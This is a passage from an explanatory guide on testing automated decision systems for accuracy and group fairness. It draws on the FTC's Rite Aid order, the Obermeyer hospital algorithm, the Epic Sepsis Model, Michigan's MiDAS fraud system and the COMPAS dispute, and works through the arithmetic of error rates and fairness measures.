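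Finally, the tests must measure any statistically significant difference in error rates (one too large to put down to chance) by characteristics such as race, ethnicity, sex, gender, age or disability, "alone or in combination". Suppose testers scan 10,000 innocent volunteers from each of four groups, and the system wrongly flags 50 Black women, 10 Black men, 10 white women and 10 white men. Analyzed separately by sex and by race, the error rate is 0.3% for women and for Black volunteers, against 0.1% for men and for white volunteers. Only the combined figures show that the higher rate is confined to Black women, at 0.5% compared with 0.1% for each other group.

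The order requires Rite Aid to address the risk that harm will fall more heavily on one group, so the company could not measure a large gap in error rates between groups and then ignore it. The order does not require the rates to be equal.

Rite Aid must get explicit consent from everyone whose biometric information it uses in a test. It must first tell them what information it will collect, why, who will receive it and how to withdraw consent. A sentence in a general privacy policy isn't enough. This prevents Rite Aid from secretly testing a system on its customers, but it makes realistic tests harder because volunteers may differ from ordinary shoppers, for example by looking towards the camera. The rule also appears to cover the people on the watchlist. Suspected shoplifters are unlikely to agree, so testers would probably need a substitute list of consenting people, about as long as the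 real one.

### When Rite Aid may not use a system

Provision III.G forbids Rite Aid to launch or keep using a system in two situations. The first is when the company lacks "competent and reliable scientific evidence" that the system's outputs are likely to be accurate. The standard for this evidence is similar to the one in the IntelliVision order, and Rite Aid must consider its evidence alongside all other relevant research. A supplier's favourable report would not be enough if better studies contradicted it.

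The order sets no maximum error rate, and "likely to be accurate" is ambiguous because it's unclear whether the absence of an alert counts as an output. In the earlier example of a million shoppers, 99.9% of all outcomes were right but 92% of alerts were wrong, so the system clearly fails if only alerts count but passes easily if non-alerts count too. The order's definition of an output mentions matches and alerts, but its definition of an inaccurate output includes false negatives, which suggests that non-alerts can count. Counting only alerts makes more sense because staff act on them.

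The other situation is that the company has reason to believe that wrong outputs may cause substantial injury, discrimination, stigma or severe emotional distress, and that changes to its programme have not substantially removed the risk in good time. This condition is stricter than the FTC's general unfairness test, under which a company can argue that the benefits outweigh the injury, because this part of the order makes no allowance for benefits such as less theft. Any large face-matching system will produce some false alerts, so Rite Aid would have to control what happens after them. For example, if staff checked identity documents before confronting anyone as a thief, a false alert would do less harm even if the software were no better.

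### What carries over to credit and hiring

Alvaro Bedoya, one of the three commissioners who approved the case, called the order a baseline for an "algorithmic fairness program" and applied the same reasoning to hiring, housing and credit (Bedoya, 2023, *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*). The four testing requirements transfer to those uses, although the evidence is different.

| Demand | Face matching | Credit or hiring tool |
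| --- | --- | --- |
| Replicate real conditions | The shop's cameras, watchlist and staff | Applicants like those the company expects, and the staff who will read the scores |
| Use independent evidence | Identity documents | Loan repayments, or ratings by managers who haven't seen the scores |
| Find causes of errors | Blurred or badly lit photographs | Outdated records, or two people's records mixed up |
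| Compare groups | Error rates by race, sex, age and disability | The same, if the company knows applicants' groups |

Checking results against independent evidence is the hardest part to apply to other systems. An identity document can show within a minute whether a face match is right, but a lender waits months or years to see whether a borrower repays, and an employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have done the job.

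The written assessment and the ban on launching without evidence of accuracy would also suit a credit or hiring tool with little change. The rules on image quality and watchlists are specific to biometrics, though tenant-screening companies similarly need to remove incorrect eviction records. The consent rule is the least suited to other tools. Lenders commonly test models on past applicants' records, and a sample limited to applicants who consented might not represent the people who apply.

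### How far the order reaches

Like the FTC's other settlements, the order binds only the company that agreed to it, along with its successors. Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and no court decided whether they were true. IAPP's *Biased AI systems face the music* nevertheless suggested that the order could serve as a template for other AI systems. The FTC told businesses that the case showed the need to test, assess and monitor biometric surveillance.

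Rite Aid can test its own biometric surveillance systems under the order, and it reports the results to its board rather than to the public. It must hire an independent assessor for its data security, but not for these tests. The FTC can demand the records. Bedoya warned that companies that break the law with such systems in future should expect an independent assessor to check the systems.

There is also no experience of how the face-matching tests would work in practice. The ban was due to last until March 2029, but Rite Aid closed its last 89 shops in autumn 2025 (Bacon, 2025, *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*).

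## How do you build a test that predicts errors in real use?

A test predicts errors in real use if its cases, inputs and correct answers resemble the ones the system will meet after launch. The Rite Aid order demands that resemblance but leaves the company to work out how to achieve it. For most automated decision systems, a developer or deployer can follow seven steps:

1. Write down the decision, the people it affects and the consequence of each kind of error.
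2. Establish the ground truth for every test case.
3. Collect cases the system has never seen, from a later period or another site, and check them for leaked answers.
4. Reproduce real inputs, including poor images, missing fields and unusual cases.
5. Test the whole process, including what staff do with the output.
6. Fix the release criteria before seeing any results.
7. Record everything.

### The decision and its errors

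Suppose a state agency wants software to detect fraud in unemployment claims. In a false positive, the software flags an honest person, who may lose her income and have to pay a penalty. In a false negative, it misses a fraudulent claim, which costs the agency money. Testers need to write down these consequences first because the release criteria will depend on how much worse one error is than the other.

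They should also write down the purpose of the decision in ordinary words, such as "find the patients who most need extra care". Data rarely include a column that records this directly, so if nobody has stated the purpose, testers can easily test the system against whatever the data do contain.

### Ground truth and proxy labels

The best ground truth comes from someone who hasn't seen the system's output. In the fraud example, experienced investigators could examine a sample of old claims, hear from the claimants and decide each case without knowing the software's answer. Two investigators should decide some of the same cases separately. If they disagree on one claim in ten, a measured error rate of 3% is not a reliable estimate of the software's errors.

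This is often too slow or expensive, so developers use a label (the recorded answer that a system learns to predict) that they already have. A label that only stands in for what the decision is about is called a proxy label. If the proxy is systematically wrong, the system learns the mistake, and a test against the same proxy can't detect it.

Smith's 2020 advice for the FTC mentions the best-known example, an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, including dedicated nurses and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. The algorithm did not use race. Its developer had trained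 it to predict what each patient's care would cost in the following year.

It looked fair by that measure. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Obermeyer and colleagues also compared the scores with patients' health. At the automatic cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions because they received less care, so an accurate forecast of cost underestimated how ill they were.

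The number of conditions is also a proxy, since a condition counts only if a doctor has diagnosed it. People who receive less care are more likely to have undiagnosed conditions, so the real gap was probably larger than the measured one.

To isolate the effect of the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. They then examined the 3% of patients each algorithm ranked highest.

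| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients in the top group almost doubled between the first label and the last. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have had little reason to worry about the choice of label, because each algorithm was reasonably good at finding both expensive and ill patients.

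The developer repeated the analysis, comparing scores with health in its own data on 3.7 million patients, and confirmed the problem. Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Changing the label to one that combined health with cost, while keeping the same inputs and training process, cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* applies this lesson by having developers check whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. It also describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury helped predict strokes. These records mainly identify people who use a lot of health care, who are probably also more likely to have a stroke diagnosed. Inputs that make no medical sense are a warning that a model may be predicting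 who sees a doctor.

Statistical checks can also help developers choose a label. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests a method that compares how readily a model learns each possible label for each group. With data from 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, the method could identify the least biased of the three labels in the health-cost case. But it chooses among labels a developer already has, so it would be less useful to a company that only records cost.

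### Selective labels

Lenders don't know whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which earlier decisions determine which cases have a known outcome. The problem also affects bail, because a court can't observe whether a person it detained would have come back for trial. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresent the accuracy and fairness of credit models for applicants as a whole.

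*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports a rare experiment in which Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applicants at random, including people it would normally have refused. 66% of them defaulted, meaning that they fell behind for at least three months in a row, compared with 39% of applicants Monedo had accepted in the usual way.

The experiment also lets us estimate roughly how many good customers the lender was turning away. Monedo had historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If that rate applied to a population like the random sample, about 16% to 27% of the people it refused would have repaid. None of these false positives can be measured by testing only on accepted loans.

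Testing a lending model on previously accepted applicants can also badly underestimate defaults. In a simulation where Kozodoi and colleagues knew every applicant's true outcome, this method estimated a default rate of about 1.4% among the loans a model approved. When the model chose from all new applicants, the actual rate was about 21%.

Random approval is the most reliable solution, but it is expensive and can hurt the borrowers who default. It may be tolerable for loans of a few hundred dollars, but hardly for mortgages. A cheaper method is to estimate the missing outcomes. Kozodoi and colleagues start with a rough probability that each refused applicant would have defaulted, which can come from the lender's existing scores. They use that probability to randomly assign each refused applicant an outcome, then calculate the model's accuracy on all applicants, both accepted and refused.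 They repeat this many times and average the results.

Kozodoi and colleagues judged the method partly by how well it estimated the model's AUC, or area under the curve. In lending, the AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen person who repays. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. Testing on accepted loans typically misestimated the AUC by 0.12, compared with 0.01 for the new method. A common correction, giving more weight to accepted applicants who resembled the refused ones, was no better than making no correction. They estimate that using the new method to set acceptance rates would raise lenders' profit by about 8%.

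All such estimates depend on how the lender made its past decisions. Monedo's approvals were fully automated, so the data contained nearly everything that had influenced them. If a loan officer also relied on an impression from an interview, two applicants with identical records might differ in ways testers can't see. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), testers can calculate a single figure if past decisions depended only on recorded information and every kind of applicant had some chance of acceptance. Without those assumptions, the data may support only a range.

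The range can be wide. Suppose a lender accepts 600 of 1,000 applicants and 60 of them default. The default rate for all applicants could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the 400 refused applicants would have defaulted, to 46%, if all of them would have. A tester who can't justify a narrower estimate should report the full range, even if it looks unhelpful.

### Unseen cases and leaked answers

A system may do well on the cases used to build it because it has memorised their peculiarities. Testers therefore set aside other cases for testing, and should make sure that no person appears in both sets. They can use cases from a later period to check whether the system still performs well when conditions change, and cases from another site to check whether it depends on one organisation's practices.

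Even unseen cases can contain leaked answers, which are pieces of information that reveal the outcome but would be unavailable or useless when the system has to decide. One example is the Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018 by Epic Systems, whose software more than half of US hospitals use. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. The model scored each patient's risk every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company had developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

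Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports that the model had an AUC of 0.63. It set off alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. It identified a patient with sepsis to whom staff had not promptly given antibiotics in only 183 stays, about one in 38 of those with an alert.

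Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the difference in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, although hospitals bill inconsistently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. But antibiotics were also among the model's inputs, and a doctor who orders them may already suspect sepsis. The model could therefore score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected it. The Michigan team excluded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened.

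Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong under its own definition, but that the definition was of little use to hospitals or patients. Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would have been appropriate for doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts, but the model would have missed more than the 67% of sepsis cases it already missed. Changing the threshold also can't improve the AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients across all thresholds.

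Testers can look for leaks by checking who entered each input in the record and when. If removing one input makes accuracy collapse, they should find out why that input was so informative. If the doctor fills it in after making the diagnosis, for example, the test is invalid.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that other outside tests of the original model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. This time, the results supported Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The original did worse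 at all four sites, with AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

False alerts remain common. Wong and colleagues set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases. At that threshold, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% of those flagged by the original. Sepsis occurred in only 2% to 7% of encounters, and false alerts are hard to avoid when a condition is that rare.

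The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied Emory's setting might miss far more cases than it expected. All four health systems had first adjusted the model to their own patients, so these results don't apply to a hospital that installs it without that adjustment. Wong and colleagues advise each hospital to run its own test.

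A test's results also depend on what it counts. At Michigan, 13% of the patients flagged during a visit had sepsis. But when Wong and colleagues counted every score above the threshold separately, sepsis followed within four hours for only 2% of the scores. The 2% figure is closer to nurses' experience if they have to respond to each alert, while 13% is more relevant if one alert puts a patient on a list for closer observation. Testers should choose the unit that matches how staff will use the alerts before they calculate any results.

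The 2026 study defined sepsis partly by orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures, and the model's alerts may have prompted some of those orders. If so, some alerts could have been counted as correct because of the orders they prompted. The effect was probably small, since the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived. This problem is hard to avoid once a system is live, but running the system before launch with its alerts hidden from clinicians prevents it.

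### Real inputs

If real users will submit incomplete records, the test has to include them. Testers are often tempted to delete these records because software handles complete ones better.

The new sepsis model needs a blood count to give reliable scores in the first hour, so Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan this removed 30% of all sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of the rest, or about 42% of the total. Staff may have recognised many of the excluded cases without the software, but the 60% figure still overstates the share of all sepsis cases a hospital can expect the model to catch.

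The same applies to other inputs that software handles badly, such as Rite Aid's night-time pictures. A test of tenant screening needs to include applicants who share a name with someone else, have recently changed their name or have no credit history. Such people may be too rare to turn up in a random sample, so testers should add them deliberately. Testers should also report these results separately, because the extra cases would otherwise distort the overall error rate. Staff who handle complaints usually know which cases to add.

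### Testing rules with cases made by hand

When software follows written rules, testers can learn more from a few invented cases than from thousands of real ones, because they can work out the correct answer to each invented case. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) shows how much testers can learn this way. The state's unemployment agency began using MiDAS in October 2013 to find fraud in benefit claims, and until August 2015 the system could decide fraud cases without a human check.

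MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. When the state reviewed some of them, 93% of the findings were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor had found earlier that only 8% of fraud findings survived an appeal. Neither figure necessarily applies to all the cases, because the reviewed cases may not have been typical and people with a strong defence are more likely to appeal. But at least 20,000 people were innocent, so more than a third of the findings were false even if all the others were correct.

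Michigan charged penalties of four times the disputed amount, the highest in the country, and took money from wages and tax refunds, according to Government Technology. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency, which oversaw unemployment insurance, later said it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

One fault alleged by the claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Inst* (2018) was a rule called income spreading, by which MiDAS added up a person's income over a three-month quarter and divided it equally among the weeks. A tester could have checked this rule with one invented claimant. She earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, loses her job, and truthfully reports no income for the other eight weeks of the quarter. The rule spreads her $6,500 over all 13 weeks, so she appears to have hidden $500 a week while claiming benefits. The correct result is "no fraud", but the software would have found a discrepancy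 in all eight weeks of her claim.

Unemployment agencies routinely serve people who work for part of a quarter and then claim benefits, and any of these claims could produce the same discrepancy.

Another simple check needs no invented claimant. Fraud requires an overpayment, since a person who received only what the state owed her has taken nothing. Yet the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the absence of any overpayment as the reason for 5% of its reversals. A tester could have searched the results of a trial run for fraud findings with no overpayment. Even one would have proved that something was wrong, without anyone having to determine whether the other results were correct.

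The agency would neither confirm nor deny that errors had also arisen when it moved data from its 30-year-old mainframe computer. Testing the rules alone would not find such errors, but testers can check for them by comparing a sample of records before and after the move.

### The whole process

According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, when MiDAS flagged a discrepancy, it automatically generated a questionnaire and then used a logic tree (a fixed series of yes-or-no rules) to decide whether the claimant had committed fraud. It made a fraud finding if the claimant didn't return the questionnaire or gave certain multiple-choice answers. The system could also collect the money by intercepting tax refunds and taking part of people's wages.

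Following an invented claimant through the entire process would have shown that some people flagged by mistake might never get a chance to explain. If she has moved house and never receives the questionnaire, the software treats her as a fraudster, even though the agency has learned nothing new about her. A tester who examined only the flags might have missed this and considered some false ones acceptable because claimants could respond. The test should therefore cover a missing reply as well as the claimant's income.

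Human review needs testing too. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors could consider patients' circumstances before enrolling them for extra care, but they removed little of the algorithm's bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Among patients with similar scores, choosing at random would have produced 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have produced 26.9%.

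Testers can measure how much human review helps by giving staff a mix of correct and incorrect outputs without telling them which is which. The staff should have the same screen, information and time as they have at work. If the software wrongly flags 1,000 people and reviewers catch 60% of the mistakes, 400 people still suffer the consequences, while a company that assumed its reviewers would catch every mistake would expect none.

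### Release criteria

Once testers have the error rates, someone has to decide whether they are low enough. A useful first step is to estimate the expected harm from each kind of error by multiplying the number of cases in which it could occur by the error rate and the severity of one error.

Suppose an agency expects 100,000 claims a year, 2,000 of them fraudulent. Version A of its software wrongly accuses 1% of honest claimants and misses 20% of frauds. Version B wrongly accuses only 0.2% of honest claimants but misses 70% of frauds. The agency gives each missed fraud a severity of 1. The table shows each version's total harm when one false accusation is as bad as one, two or five missed frauds.

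| | False accusations | Missed frauds | Harm at severity 1 | Harm at severity 2 | Harm at severity 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version A | 980 | 400 | 1,380 | 2,360 | 5,300 |
| Version B | 196 | 1,400 | 1,596 | 1,792 | 2,380 |
| No system | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

If the errors are equally bad, version A does the least harm. If a false accusation is twice as bad, the agency should choose version B. If it is five times as bad, the agency should launch neither. Since the same test results can support any of these choices, the agency must decide how bad each error is before it sees the results. Otherwise a manager who wants to launch version A can decide afterwards that false accusations aren't so serious.

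People who risk a false accusation may judge severity differently from people who run the agency, so it makes sense to consult both. They needn't agree on an exact number. In this example, version B is best for any severity between about 1.3 and 3.1.

Testers can easily forget to compare a system with what would happen without it. The alternative is often an existing process, such as human investigators, and testers should measure its errors on the same cases. The system's error rate alone doesn't show whether it would be an improvement.

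The agency shouldn't judge the system by total harm alone, because many trivial benefits can outweigh a few ruined lives in that total. It can also set a maximum rate for each serious error, overall and for each group of people. It should apply these limits to the upper end of the plausible range for each error rate, since a small test may produce a low figure by luck. The criteria should also include whether, after a failure, the agency will abandon the system, restrict it to simpler cases, or repair it and test it again on new cases.

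### Records

A complete record lists the software version and threshold, the source and dates of the test cases, the definition of the ground truth, and every case the testers left out and why. It also includes the release criteria, the date the agency set them, and the results of every run, including failures.

Repeated testing can make a useless change look like an improvement. Suppose a developer tries 20 new versions, none better than the old one, and each has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A report that covered only a version that passed would look convincing. To prevent this, the developer can use one set of cases to choose between versions and keep a separate, unused set for the final test.

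Someone with the power to stop the system also has to read the records. Michigan's records showed that officials should have known about the data problem more than a year before August 2015, when they stopped using MiDAS to issue accusations without a human check.

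## How are outcomes compared across groups of consumers?

Testers compare groups by calculating the same rates for each one, such as the share of applicants a system approves or the share of qualified applicants it rejects. A system can treat two groups almost equally by one measure and very unequally by another. If the share of applicants who are qualified differs between the groups, no realistic system can make all the common measures equal, so a company has to decide which differences would do the most harm.

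*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes disaggregated evaluation as a standard way of looking for unfair bias. The method usually requires data on each person's group, which companies often lack.

### One tool, two groups

Suppose a letting company uses a tool that rejects applicants it predicts will fall behind with the rent. Group A has 8,000 applicants, of whom 10% would fall behind. Group B has 2,000, of whom 20% would. Assume also that testers know whether each applicant would have fallen behind, although a real letting company never learns this about the people it rejects.

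| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-payers rejected (true positives) | 480 | 240 |
| Good applicants rejected (false positives) | 480 | 240 |
| Non-payers approved (false negatives) | 320 | 160 |
| Good applicants approved (true negatives) | 6,720 | 1,360 |
| **All applicants** | **8,000** | **2,000** |

The tool is correct for 90% of applicants in group A and 80% in group B. Overall accuracy is again a poor measure of the tool, because a landlord who approved everyone would get the same scores.

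The other measures use the same counts but divide them differently.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval rate | everyone approved ÷ all applicants | 88% | 76% |
| False positive rate | good applicants rejected ÷ all good applicants | 6.7% | 15% |
| False negative rate | non-payers approved ÷ all non-payers | 40% | 40% |
| Predictive value of a rejection | non-payers rejected ÷ everyone rejected | 50% | 50% |
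| Predictive value of an approval | good applicants approved ÷ everyone approved | 95.5% | 89.5% |

### Approval rates and the four-fifths rule

The selection rate ratio is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the rate for the most favoured group. Here it is 76% ÷ 88%, or 0.86. The ratio shows whether members of one group get the flat, job or loan less often, whatever the reason.

Under a rule of thumb in US hiring guidelines from 1978, the EEOC (2024), the federal agency for discrimination at work, generally treats a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact, so the tenant-screening tool would pass. New York City's audit law for hiring tools uses the same kind of ratio. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. National Law Review reports that withdrawal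 would not affect how other agencies apply them.

The four-fifths rule was not meant as a strict pass mark. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A larger difference may not count if it is based on small numbers and could be due to chance.

The rule is also lenient when a system approves most people. A tool that approved 99% of group A and 80% of group B would pass with a ratio of 0.81, although it rejected members of group B 20 times as often. The rule is much stricter when approvals are rare. An employer that hired 2% of one group and 1.5% of another would fail with a ratio of 0.75. Testers should therefore also report rejection rates, which are 12% and 24% in the tenant example.

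Under the EEOC guidelines, agencies first check the final result of the whole selection process. If it shows no adverse impact, they usually don't examine each step. This could hide a problem in a screening tool, because a later interview that favoured group B might balance the totals without helping the good applicants the tool had already rejected.

The selection rate ratio needs no ground truth, so a landlord can calculate it across all applicants, including those it refused, on the day it decides. This makes it useful when exclusion itself is the harm, or when testers suspect that the recorded outcomes are biased. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers equal selection rates well suited to hiring and university admissions, where a law or policy may call for them, but hard to justify for predicting crime. However, the ratio does not measure whether the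 decisions were right, so a tool that approved people at random would score a perfect 1.

### False positive and false negative rates

The false positive rate is the chance that a good applicant is turned away. In group A it is 6.7% and in group B it is 15%, so a good applicant in group B is 2.25 times as likely to be wrongly refused the flat. The tool passes the four-fifths rule despite this difference.

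The false positive rate is the most relevant measure when a wrong flag hurts the person flagged, as in a refused loan, a false accusation of theft or a fraud penalty. Suppose each wrong rejection costs an applicant $300 in extra fees and temporary lodging. The average cost per good applicant is then $20 in group A and $45 in group B. Chouldechova makes a similar calculation for criminal sentences. If a high-risk label leads to a longer sentence, the average extra penalty for people who would not have reoffended depends directly on the difference in false positive rates.

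The false negative rate matters more to the individual when being flagged leads to help. In the hospital algorithm described earlier, a false negative was a sick patient who did not get extra care. Here, it is an applicant the tool approves who then does not pay rent, and the landlord bears most of the cost. The false negative rate is 40% in both groups.

Testers can express the gap between two groups by subtracting one rate from the other or by dividing them. *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness in Law Enforcement* (2026) describes the common practice of subtracting the lowest group's rate from the highest, which gives 8.3 percentage points for false positives here. Subtraction shows how many more people per hundred the tool harms in one group, while division shows how many times higher that group's rate is. When errors are rare, the difference can look small even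 though the ratio is large. Rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 are less than 0.1 percentage points apart, but one is 100 times the other.

### Predictive value and calibration

Predictive value is the chance that a particular output, such as a rejection, is correct. Half of the rejected applicants in each group would have failed to pay, so a rejection is equally reliable for both, which researchers call predictive parity. It matters most to people who act on an output, such as a landlord weighing a rejection or a guard responding to an alert. If alerts about one group were wrong far more often, a guard who treated all alerts alike would confront innocent members of that group on weaker evidence.

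*Measuring What Matters* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of harm. Allocative harm is unequal access to resources, which testers can look for in selection rates and error rates. Quality-of-service harm occurs when a product works less well for some people, and one sign of it is a difference in predictive value between groups. For example, a landlord who gets worse predictions about one group may demand larger deposits from everyone in it.

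Predictive value can be equal across groups for rejections but differ for approvals. A landlord who looked only at rejections would miss that about 4.5% of approved applicants in group A would fail to pay, compared with 10.5% in group B.

Many tools give a score rather than a yes or no. A score is calibrated if it corresponds to the same risk in every group:

P(fails to pay | score *s*, group A) = P(fails to pay | score *s*, group B), for every score *s*.

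That is Chouldechova's definition. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) also requires the score to equal the risk, so that 20% of the people who score 20% fail to pay. The tenant-screening tool could meet both definitions if it gave the following scores and rejected everyone who scored 50%.

| Score | Group A: applicants | Group A: would fail to pay | Group B: applicants | Group B: would fail to pay |
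| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 6,800 | 272 | 900 | 36 |
| 20% | 240 | 48 | 620 | 124 |
| 50% | 960 | 480 | 480 | 240 |

Every score is exactly right for both groups. Approved applicants in group B more often fail to pay only because more of them score 20% instead of 4%. Calibration is the measure to check when a business uses the score itself, for instance to set a deposit or an interest rate, because if the score understated one group's risk and overstated another's, the business would charge the second group too much.

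### Why the measures cannot all be equal

The tool in the example has equal false negative rates and equally reliable rejections, yet unequal false positive rates. This follows from the base rates. Let *p* be the base rate, FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV the predictive value of a rejection. In a group of *N* applicants:

1. There are *pN* non-payers, and the tool rejects *pN*(1 − FNR) of them.
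2. For every non-payer it rejects, it also rejects (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV good applicants.
3. There are (1 − *p*)*N* good applicants in total. Dividing the number rejected by this total gives the false positive rate.

Chouldechova puts the result in one equation:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For group A this is 0.1/0.9 × 1 × 0.6, or 6.7%. For group B it is 0.2/0.8 × 1 × 0.6, or 15%. Only the first term differs between the groups. The designer can make any two of the three measures equal across the groups, but the third will then differ because the base rates differ.

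| What stays equal to group A | What has to change in group B |
| --- | --- |
| False negative rate (40%) and predictive value (50%) | False positive rate is 15% instead of 6.7% |
| False negative rate (40%) and false positive rate (6.7%) | Predictive value is 69% instead of 50% |
| Predictive value (50%) and false positive rate (6.7%) | False negative rate is 73% instead of 40% |

These combinations are arithmetically possible, but a particular tool may not be able to achieve them. The second row, for example, requires a tool that separates payers from non-payers in group B better than the current one does.

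Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar result for scores. They require that scores be calibrated, that people who have the trait receive the same average score in both groups, and that people who don't have it do too. In the example, good applicants score 7.5% on average in group A and 15.9% in group B, so the tool doesn't meet all three conditions even though its scores are perfectly calibrated.

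If two groups have different rates of non-payment, a calibrated tool can give both the same average score for good applicants and the same average score for non-payers only if it predicts perfectly. Let *p* be a group's rate of non-payment, *x* the average score of its good applicants and *y* the average score of its non-payers. In a calibrated tool, a group's average score equals *p*, so (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, which rearranges to *x* = *p*(1 + *x* − *y*). If *x* and *y* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, 1 + *x* − *y* must be zero. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, every good applicant must then score 0 and every non-payer 1.

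The only two exceptions to the theorem are perfect prediction and equal base rates across groups. Even a system that only approximately satisfies all three conditions must have nearly perfect predictions or groups with nearly equal base rates. The theorem applies to human judges and letting agents as much as to software.

Another exception to Chouldechova's equation is a tool that never rejects a good applicant. Its false positive rate is zero and its predictive value is 100% in both groups, and it can miss the same share of non-payers in each. Its approvals would still be less reliable in group B, so it is not an exception to the theorem about scores.

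Better prediction can still make the conflict less harmful. Suppose a new version of the tool still catches 60% of non-payers, but now 80% of the people it rejects are non-payers. It would wrongly reject 1.7% of good applicants in group A and 3.8% in group B. The second rate is still 2.25 times the first, so a company that looked only at the ratio would miss the improvement. But the gap has shrunk from 8.3 points to 2.1, and the number of good applicants who lose a flat has fallen from 720 to 180.

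### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict between measures became widely known through COMPAS, a tool used in US criminal courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared its scores for more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida, with their later arrests. According to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*, 61% of the people COMPAS expected to reoffend were arrested within two years. The tool was wrong about Black and white defendants at roughly the same rate, but Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high risk. White defendants who did reoffend were labelled low risk more often than Black defendants who did.

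In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, denied that the tool was racially biased. It argued that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for Black and white defendants. Flores and colleagues, who also criticized ProPublica, argued that calibration was the right test and that COMPAS passed it.

Chouldechova analysed the records of 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants and found that the figures cited by both sides of the COMPAS dispute were correct. COMPAS was approximately calibrated, and its high-risk labels were about equally reliable for both groups at the cut-off ProPublica used and at higher ones, but its error rates differed between the groups at every cut-off. Some critics thought ProPublica's cut-off of 4 on a ten-point scale was too low and preferred 7, but a significant imbalance remained at 7.

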